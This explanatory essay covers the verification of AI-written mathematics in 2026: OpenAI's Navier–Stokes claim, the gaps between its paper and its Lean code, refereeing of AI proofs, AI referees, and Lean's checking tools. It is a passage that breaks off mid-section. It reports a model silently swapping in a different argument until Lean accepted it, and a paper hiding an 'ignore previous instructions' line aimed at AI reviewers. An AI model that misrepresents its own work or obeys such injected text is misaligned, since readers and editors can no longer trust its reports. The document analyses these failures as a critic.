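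The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours producing and checking the Lean version. NPR estimated from OpenAI's public prices that the Navier–Stokes work cost $6–10 million.

OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on 8 September, at first on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check it yet. OpenAI then published a 166-page paper and the Lean code. OpenAI initially claimed that the equations can develop a singularity, but The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published claim was narrower, because it specified which of the official statements OpenAI had proved.

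### Which version of the problem OpenAI solved

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | What one has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of three-dimensional space | None | Smooth solutions always exist |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Smooth solutions always exist |
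| C | All of three-dimensional space | Any suitable smooth force | In some case, no smooth solution exists for all time |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Any suitable smooth force | In some case, no smooth solution exists for all time |

OpenAI claims C and D. The description of its Lean repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, states the two formal theorems in words: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts for all time. For C, this means no such solution whose energy stays bounded. The repository also has instructions for Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a separately written statement.

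If A is false, then C is true, because zero force counts as a smooth force. But A and C could both be true, if some forced flows break down and every unforced flow stays smooth. OpenAI's proof therefore leaves A undecided. In its example, the fluid starts at rest, so it would never move without the force.

This is why people disagreed about how much OpenAI had solved. The official description includes the force in its equations, but Scientific American reports that most experts leave it out because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow breaks down. A checker will therefore find that the theorem matches the official text but not the question most experts had in mind. In the Yang–Mills dispute, by contrast, Woit argues that the official text itself excludes what OpenAI proved.

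The requirement that the force f be smooth also matters. Without it, one could put almost any incompressible flow that breaks down into the equations and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. Usually f would then become infinite at the moment of breakdown, and the flow would break down only because an infinite force had pushed it. OpenAI had to find a flow in which the other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. If a formal statement required f to be smooth only before the breakdown, the problem would be far easier and the theorem would be worth much less. Someone reading the Lean definitions should therefore check that f must be smooth at the moment of breakdown too.

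The method wasn't entirely new. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the technique of using the force to cause a breakdown. *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* in Science News explains that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used it, with help from AI models, to solve the forced Euler problem. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their approach and adopted it.

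In *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Howlett reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this, but also notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method. OpenAI says that nobody there saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute is about credit for the approach, not whether the theorem is true or new.

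### The Lean proof and the paper

On 6 October Alexander Bastounis, Francesco Circelli and Anders Hansen published their comparison of OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. They compared individual estimates in detail and found two clear mismatches.

One is in a step that solves an equation Nφ = F, where N measures the rate of change in a fixed direction and F is a known smooth function of two variables that repeats in both. The usual way to do this is to write F as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and divide the size of each wave by a number that depends on k. Some of these numbers are small, so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|. The solution stays under control if the waves in F shrink fast enough as |k| grows, and every further derivative of F that one can bound makes them shrink by another factor of that kind. The two versions bound the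 solution like this:

> Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
>
> Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖G‖ᵣ is the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches, and C and K don't depend on F. In the paper, four extra derivatives are enough. One makes up for the division, and the other three leave a sum of terms like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses five. The paper's estimate implies the Lean one, because allowing another derivative can't make the right-hand side smaller. The Lean estimate doesn't imply the paper's, so the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's estimate. The theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger estimate, since the complete Lean proof works with the weaker one.

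The other mismatch is in the proof of uniqueness. To prove C, one must construct a solution that breaks down and show that no other solution with the same starting conditions and force stays smooth. OpenAI's paper therefore takes two solutions and shows that their difference is zero. This requires bounding the effect of the pressure at the edge of a large ball. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference in velocity. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and it doesn't imply the paper's bound.

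The arguments also differ. For one step, the paper cites a published theorem, but the Lean proof relies instead on a more elementary fact and an extra derivative, perhaps because that was easier to formalise.

Bastounis and colleagues put their concerns about both passages to GPT-6 Astra, which identified the same discrepancies. They describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. They expect more discrepancies both here and in OpenAI's Euler proof, though they have made only preliminary checks of the Euler proof. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

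A small example of theirs shows that a Lean file can compile even when the argument it was meant to formalise is wrong. The claim to be proved is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" that relied on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 p is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that compiled but used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the one they had submitted.

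This happens because the model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. If the model can't get a step from the paper to work, replacing that step with a different one still counts as success.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because some texts define objects whose existence no algorithm can decide. This result doesn't stop a person or a model from translating a particular paper correctly, so it is less useful to a checker than the examples from OpenAI's proof.

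OpenAI responded, according to Hindustan Times, that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible and doesn't threaten the theorem, but it means that Lean has checked only one of the proofs and people still have to check the other. OpenAI describes the repository as containing formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers, which a reader could easily take to mean that Lean has verified the papers.

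### Where acceptance stands

By late September few mathematicians thought the result was wrong. Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that there seemed to be a consensus that the proof was correct. But he complained that the paper doesn't distinguish important parts from routine ones, and Buckmaster called it "terribly written". James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. He was among 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement about the conflict between AI companies' goals and those of mathematicians.

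The October study makes this complaint more serious. A reader who gets stuck on a step in the paper can't rely on the Lean code to explain it, because the code may contain a different step. Later that month, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told a Royal Society meeting that AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

The theorem is therefore broadly accepted, mostly because of Lean. Journalists disagree about whether this solves the problem. Howlett wrote on the day of the announcement that somebody had solved a Millennium problem for the second time. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* still counted the Poincaré conjecture as the only one solved. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

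A newer claim concerns the version that most experts had in mind. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper in which they claim that a flow can break down with no outside force. If they are right, A is false. According to Hindustan Times, the fluid "starts out calm", which presumably means that its initial motion is smooth, since a fluid at rest with nothing pushing it stays at rest.

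This result has been checked much less than OpenAI's. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it when it was announced. Days later, no outsider had yet reported confirming that its formal statement correctly expresses the problem. The proof also depends on a numerical certificate that the team had not yet released, so outsiders could not have checked all of it.

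## Reading and refereeing a proof written by AI

Once a reviewer has settled what a proof is supposed to establish, the next step is to check whether it does. A proof assistant can check a formal proof, but an expert has to read informal proofs, including most of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026.

### How an expert looks for mistakes

Experts look first for the step that the proof most depends on, often a single lemma, because if that step fails the rest hardly matters. The best public record of experts doing this with AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians solve research problems and give them to AI systems before publishing the solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports what about 30 referees found in 39 such proofs.

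The quickest test of a theorem or lemma is to try it on an example. One First Proof problem starts with weights that add up to 1, each of which is kept independently with probability p. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the chance of keeping a total of at least p is at least p.

Suppose someone submits a proof that this works for every p. A reader can try three weights of 1/3 and p = 0.4. One weight isn't enough, so at least two coins must land heads, and the chance of that is

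> 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4. The theorem is false, so the reader knows that the proof contains a mistake before reading a line of it. The referees did much the same with a real answer to this problem. It depended on a lemma comparing two probabilities, and they constructed an explicit counterexample to the lemma.

Readers also check whether an argument would prove something false or still open. A proof of the four-colour theorem that never used the flatness of the map would apply equally to maps on a ring doughnut, some of which need seven colours, so it would have to be wrong. Another AI-written answer to the problem about weights relied on a lemma it presented as known. The referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version of the lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open, so the lemma, if true, would be a bigger result than the theorem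 it was supposed to help prove.

Readers can check an inequality about lengths and volumes by changing the scale. One AI-written proof stated two inequalities about a pair of four-dimensional boxes. Enlarging both boxes by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A referee can do this check in a minute or two without understanding the derivation.

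Checking citations takes longer, because the reader has to open the source and check that the theorem is there, that it is the result the proof needs, and that its conditions hold. One proof cited a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially equivalent to the one Guth wanted proved, and it does not appear in his paper. Another proof cited a real result but stated that it holds everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a negligible set of exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding the error.

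### Why the mistakes are hard to see

Abouzaid and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in the referees' reports. The AI systems worked out the routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest step, sometimes by saying that it followed from "standard arguments". One proof included an explanation that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Another was clear while the material was easy, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that cited important books and papers unrelated to the claim.

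Fluent writing in an AI-generated proof can mislead readers because they judge it as they would a human author's. Human authors who are careful about small steps have usually thought about the large ones, and confused authors usually write confusingly, so referees use these signs to decide where to slow down. A language model can write equally fluent sentences whether or not it has an argument, so its care over easy algebra is little evidence that the lemma on the next page is sound. Where "it is standard that" appears in an AI-written proof, readers should stop and ask for the details.

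Awkward writing is also a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. Referees passed a topology proof that contained the phrase "it structurally mandates" and notation that most mathematicians would call incorrect. Referees of a lattice theory proof judged it "essentially flawless", although one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved that the proof was hard to check line by line.

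Some of the correct proofs also used published work without credit. Richard Schwartz set a problem related to his recently published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and two of those three didn't cite it, although they used his labels B, T, D and H. Referees said that a person's paper would probably be rejected immediately for this. Missing citations make a proof harder to check, because the reader can't compare a doubtful step with the original.

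### How often experts find the proofs correct

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a research system called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems then marked open on Thomas Bloom's website (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). The system's AI verifier read each answer, and 212 came back as possibly correct.

Human mathematicians then took over. Most of those who did the first round weren't experts on the problem in front of them, and they aimed to narrow the field quickly. This left 27 candidates for specialists to study carefully. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question itself was open-ended. The results for the other 200 were:

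| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question (included in the 63) | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 50 correct answers solved questions that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős's own paper had left out a condition, but more often the system had picked the wrong meaning of a technical term. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, eight already had solutions in the literature, which left five that appeared to be new. That number had been nine before people found earlier work, which took longer than checking the mathematics. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five was worth a research paper by itself.

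These figures describe answers that had already passed an AI verifier, so the share of correct answers among all 700 was probably lower. Quick grading by non-experts may also have put a few answers in the wrong row. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) reports that experts gave the same system a much higher score, 95.1 per cent, on olympiad-style problems. Erdős problems may lack the clear statement and short solution that an olympiad problem always has.

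First Proof lies between the two, because its problems come from research but have known solutions. Its first round, in February 2026, had no formal grading scheme (*First Proof*, 2026). OpenAI attempted all ten problems and acknowledged that, without expert review, it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

For the second round the organisers ran the systems themselves. They chose ten problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages and gave each system 24 hours without human help. They replaced the systems' names with those of animals, and at least two specialists reported on each proof. An answer with a mistake could still pass with "minor revisions" if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it, so confident that nobody would need to look at the correction. Counting the published decisions gives:

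| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the AI's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 proofs (44 per cent) passed. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from producing anything for one problem, and faults also corrupted parts of Momus's run. The most impressive proof was ProofCouncil's answer to a problem about random equations, which used a different method from the human solution and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

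The organisers released a third round on 14 October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. Referees scored each proof from −1 to 1, and 0.5 counted as a pass. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine passes for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, and none for the open-weight system Humanize. Siege submitted nothing for five problems and scored zero on each, so three of the five proofs it submitted passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this scoring takes account of the work a wrong proof creates for its reader.

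The best systems have therefore improved a good deal since the Erdős study, but ten problems are a small sample and the problems changed between rounds. Every problem also had a human proof of at most twelve pages. An open problem may have no proof that short, so the pass rate on open problems could be much lower.

### What a referee's acceptance is worth

Suppose a referee receives 1,000 claimed proofs, of which 31.5 per cent are correct, as in the Erdős study. She accepts all 315 correct ones and catches 90 per cent of the 685 faulty ones, which leaves 68.5 that she accepts by mistake. The chance that a proof she has accepted is correct is

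> 315 / (315 + 68.5) = 0.82.

If a referee accepts every correct proof and rejects nine in ten faulty ones, almost one in five accepted proofs is still wrong when only about 30% of the submitted proofs are correct. More generally, if a share q of the proofs is correct and the referee accepts all of these and a share m of the faulty ones, the chance that an accepted proof is correct is q / (q + (1 − q)m).

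A second referee reduces m. If her mistakes are independent of the first referee's, she catches 90 per cent of what he missed, and m falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. But the faulty proofs that he missed are likely to be the most convincing ones, and she may have the same training and skim the same "standard" step. If she misses half of the faulty proofs that he missed, m falls only to 5 per cent. The table shows the effect for four values of q, assuming that one referee catches 90 per cent of faulty proofs.

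| Share of claimed proofs that are correct | One referee | Two referees, the second missing half of what the first missed | Two independent referees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5% (Erdős answers, December 2025) | 82.1% | 90.2% | 97.9% |
| 44% (First Proof, all systems, June 2026) | 88.5% | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| 70% (GPT-6 Astra, First Proof, October 2026) | 95.9% | 97.9% | 99.6% |
| 90% (ProofCouncil, First Proof, October 2026) | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

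Better models help a lot under these assumptions, but the 90 per cent catch rate is only an illustration and may change as models improve. A stronger model probably makes fewer crude mistakes, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to find. If 90 per cent of its proofs are correct but a referee catches only half of the faulty ones, an accepted proof has a 94.7 per cent chance of being correct. That is slightly lower than for a model that is right 70 per cent of the time and makes mistakes a referee can usually catch.

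The calculation also depends on what "correct" means. Only 6.5 per cent of the Erdős answers were correct and answered the intended question. If a referee catches 90 per cent of the rest, including answers to a different question, an answer she accepts has only a 41 per cent chance of being both correct and an answer to the intended question.

### The Kepler conjecture

All of this applies only if a referee can check the whole proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that a whole panel of referees could not finish checking. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74 per cent, which is the density of oranges stacked in the usual way at a greengrocer's.

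*Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees. After four years, according to Xataka, a Spanish technology site, they said they were 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. More time or more referees would probably not have removed the remaining doubt, because twelve referees give little more protection than one against an error in a part that none of them can check.

The two referees of the four-colour proof had an easier job, since one had his own programs and the other had Appel beside him.

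Hales decided to have a machine check the whole proof. He announced the project in January 2003 and called it Flyspeck, a word containing the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". He and his collaborators finished in August 2014. The referees had been right about the theorem, but nobody could have known this from their report. For more than eleven years, mathematicians had to decide for themselves how far to trust a theorem when its referees were 99 per cent certain of the proof.

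### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

Refereeing can also fail because there are too many proofs. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (The Indian Express) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which said that even if a problem was open, the model was meant to "resolve it and present a full solution". Such a prompt may well encourage a model to present a full proof when it hasn't found one.

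International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reports Kontorovich's comment that a human would instantly have won a Fields Medal for it.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof. It also revised 14 more, and Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements and clearer assumptions among the changes. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American,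 says experts detected a significant error. If OpenAI found the problems itself, it could presumably have done so before publishing.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked, which includes about 420 of the remaining manuscripts. At two reports each, the minimum in First Proof, these would need about 840 reports. The 30 First Proof referees met for two days and wrote roughly three reports each, on proofs of at most twelve pages. At that rate, OpenAI's manuscripts would occupy about 280 specialists for two days, or longer if the papers are longer. The specialists would also have no human solutions for comparison.

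Mathematicians first had to work out what OpenAI's manuscripts contained. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the summaries, which fill about 40 pages, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered seven relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. This seems the obvious improvement, since referees could then have used their time on a smaller batch and on questions that can't be settled with Lean.

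Poor writing made the job harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the results, but the group has not endorsed them.

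Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. This would help referees, especially if OpenAI included the failed proofs. The company chose which results to publish, and outsiders don't know how many convincing but wrong proofs it discarded or how it recognised them, so they can't estimate q for the published manuscripts. Feng and colleagues published their failures along with their successes, so the calculation above could start from their figures.

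### AI models as referees

With so many proofs and so few specialists, people are bound to ask AI models to referee them. Models are cheap to run and can read a 500-page manuscript without getting tired. The evidence so far suggests that they are useful for sorting proofs and finding mistakes, but much less useful for confirming that a proof is correct.

The AI verifier in the Erdős study was useful for sorting answers. It rejected 488 of the 700, which saved people from reading them. If none of those was correct, the share of correct answers rose from 9 per cent among all 700 to about 30 per cent among those it accepted. Nobody graded the rejected answers, however, so some of them may have been correct. More than two thirds of the gradable answers it accepted were fundamentally flawed, so a journal could not have used it in place of a referee.

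Several AI referees may also make the same mistake. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, built on Nvidia's Nemotron models, that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its own verifier and a separate jury of models both gave credit for its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point out of seven. On these two problems the jury did not catch what the verifier had missed, which is a worse result than the middle column of the table above. Models trained on similar text with similar methods probably tend to accept the same bad arguments.

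The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes sensible precautions in grading proofs of the same olympiad problems. A model other than the one that wrote the proof, from the same company or another, audited each answer, and three past olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. An answer got no points if any essential step was unproved. Grading began only after the proof-writing had ended, so the system couldn't adjust its proofs to suit the grader.

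Research proofs are a harder test. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the First Proof referee reports into a benchmark for AI referees, with 16 proofs that contain 24 known errors. Thirteen of the proofs are flawed, so a model that rejected every proof would be right 81 per cent of the time. A useful score therefore has to count how many of the 24 errors the model locates. The benchmark gives only a rough estimate of how often a model rejects correct proofs, because it contains just three of them and each wrong rejection raises that rate by 33 percentage points.

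False alarms matter. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that she asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of OpenAI's most prominent October results and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". The verdict may have been right or wrong, but the part she quotes doesn't identify a faulty step. A model trained before the result existed may have rejected the claim only because it seemed implausible, as it did to many mathematicians.

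Authors can also manipulate an AI referee. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, telling any AI reader to ignore its previous instructions and give a good review. A human referee would have dismissed the instruction. A model trained to satisfy an AI referee could learn subtler ways to manipulate it.

An AI referee's objection is far easier to check than its approval. Someone can confirm in minutes that Lemma 3 fails for a particular set of numbers, or that a cited paper contains no Proposition 9.1, but confirming that the whole proof is correct requires refereeing it. An editor could reasonably use several models to check each step for errors and look up each citation, send the author any objection that a person can quickly confirm, and still give the proof to a human expert if the models find nothing.

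## Having a proof assistant check the proof

In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He had spent much of the previous year obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin led the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished in 2022. According to a talk on Lean's website, the proof needed only minor corrections, and the team simplified it without fully understanding it. In Quanta Magazine's podcast *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* (2022), the host, Steven Strogatz, called the outcome a public relations win for the software.

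Commelin's team wanted to find any mistakes and followed the argument as they wrote the code. Scholze described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". By contrast, an AI model that writes a million lines of Lean revises the code until Lean accepts it, and often nobody reads the result. The Lean reference manual recommends stricter checks for "malicious" proofs than for honest ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The stricter checks should work even if the code is misleading, and the manual doesn't claim that the models mean any harm.

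### From source code to verdict

Here is a three-line theorem in Lean. If p and q are both true, then q and p are both true:

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro h.right
  exact h.left
```

The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. A large program called the elaborator runs them and translates the theorem into Lean's much smaller core language. The kernel then receives roughly this:

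```lean
theorem and_flip : ∀ (p q : Prop), And p q → And q p :=
  fun (p q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
    @And.intro q p (@And.right p q h) (@And.left p q h)
```

The tactics are gone, and the details that Lean lets authors leave out are now written in full. The result is a function that takes two statements p and q and a proof h of "p and q", and returns a proof of "q and p".

The kernel works out the type of each piece, starting from the inside:

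1. h proves `And p q`, so `And.right p q h` proves q and `And.left p q h` proves p.
2. `And.intro q p` needs a proof of q followed by a proof of p, which is what it gets, so the whole expression proves `And q p`.
3. This is what the theorem claims, so the kernel accepts it.

If the two inner proofs were swapped, `And.intro` would get a proof of p where it needs a proof of q, and the kernel would reject the theorem. In an even smaller example from the slide deck *Lean*, the proof that 3 is odd uses the number 1, because 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. The proof fails if 1 is replaced with 2.

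With this design, mistakes in the tactics do little harm, because the kernel should reject any bad proof that a faulty tactic produces. The kernel also has to check every new definition, including definitions of new types, and this checking is harder to program than the example suggests.

Next comes the list of axioms, the statements that a proof uses without proving them. The command `#print axioms and_flip` reports that this theorem uses none. Most serious mathematics in Lean uses some or all of three standard axioms:

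| Axiom | What it says, roughly |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| `Classical.choice` | One can pick a member of any collection known to have one |
| `Quot.sound` | If one groups objects by some relation, related objects count as equal |

Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. A leftover `sorry` appears there as `sorryAx`. An author can also declare any statement to be an axiom, including the one they are supposed to prove.

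Jason Rute (2025), who was worried about small theorems that nobody looks at closely, wouldn't rule out extra axioms completely. An axiom could stand in for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But Rute thought each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

The axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` appears if a proof gets part of its result by running compiled code. Compiled code runs much faster than the kernel, which helps with a large case check like the one in the four-colour proof. But the reader then has to trust Lean's compiler as well, and separate checkers can't confirm the calculation because they don't have the compiler.

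All the checking described so far happens inside a program that also runs the author's code. Lean files can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean is compiling the file and can do almost anything, such as adding a theorem without sending it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker catches simple tricks of this kind by running the compiled proofs through the kernel again. But it assumes that the compiled files are valid, and a determined attacker could tamper with them.

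Exporting the proof is safer. The program lean4export writes out the definitions, statements and proofs in the core language. The exported file contains no tactics or metaprograms, so a separate checker can read it as plain data and check everything from the start.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard turned all this into four questions to ask when somebody says a proof was "checked in Lean". He published them on 12 November 2026 in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a post on his blog Xena. Xataka lists the questions and describes how people answered each one for the Riemann hypothesis later that month.

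| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | Someone who knows the subject and Lean reads it, with its definitions |
| Does the code compile? | Lean's build command, `lake build`, run in a sandbox |
| Does the code prove exactly that statement? | Comparator |
| Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean? | Independent checkers, such as nanoda |

There is no tool for answering the first question. A mathematician who knows Lean can often answer it easily, but the statement can depend on a lot of code. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code that Mathlib didn't have.

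The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file stating the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. About 5,600 of these contain the definitions that matter, including those of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit into none of the infinite families. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

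If Lean accepts the proof, that is some evidence that the definitions are right, even though the proof relies on them. If a definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Lean shouldn't accept a proof of it. This reasoning is weaker for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove. If the definition of "simple" left out some groups, the theorem could still be true and provable but would cover less than people thought.

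Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. That leaves about 250 results whose code does state the main theorem. The Indian Express reported 300 manuscripts, but the two figures may not be comparable, since one result can have several manuscripts.

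Few people have a computer that can compile the largest proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, since code from an AI model could in theory delete his files. He soon ran out of memory, and told the company that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled. Using Anthropic's machine was reasonable for a first look, but it made the check less independent than if he had used his own.

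The third question is necessary because Lean is so flexible. A file can change what ordinary symbols mean, or use a metaprogram to prove something other than the statement on the screen. Comparator, a tool from the non-profit that develops Lean (the Lean FRO), deals with this by keeping the statement and the proof apart. For the Riemann hypothesis, the file that the reviewer writes could be as short as this:

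```lean
import Mathlib

theorem rh : RiemannHypothesis := by
  sorry
```

This is the challenge file, and the author of the proof supplies a solution file with a theorem of the same name. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, exports it, and runs the kernel on the exported proof outside the sandbox, where the author's metaprograms can't interfere. According to Comparator's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, a pass means that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge and uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

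The instructions also warn reviewers not to compile the solution beforehand, because its code could alter the challenge file and make them check the wrong statement. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, nanoda can be added as a second checker. An older tool, SafeVerify, also compares a submitted proof with a separate specification.

Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's Lean proofs would fail any of these tests, but by mid-November nobody had run the tests systematically on the whole release. Until somebody does, accompanying Lean code is little more than an encouraging sign about a paper.

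### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question would have seemed slightly overcautious at the start of 2026. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few bugs of this kind in Lean over many years, but AI models then became very good at finding them.

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false theorem. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Such programs could already get false theorems accepted by cruder means, so the release notes from Lean (2026) say that the bug created no new danger and that comparator was unaffected.

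The next one was more serious. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a rule that halves a positive whole number if it's even, and triples it and adds 1 if it's odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 6, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved or disproved it.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Anything follows from a false statement, so a kernel that accepts a proof of `False` could be made to accept any theorem. The disproof therefore gave no evidence about whether the Collatz conjecture is true.

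*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains what went wrong. Lean users can define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. Such a definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees.

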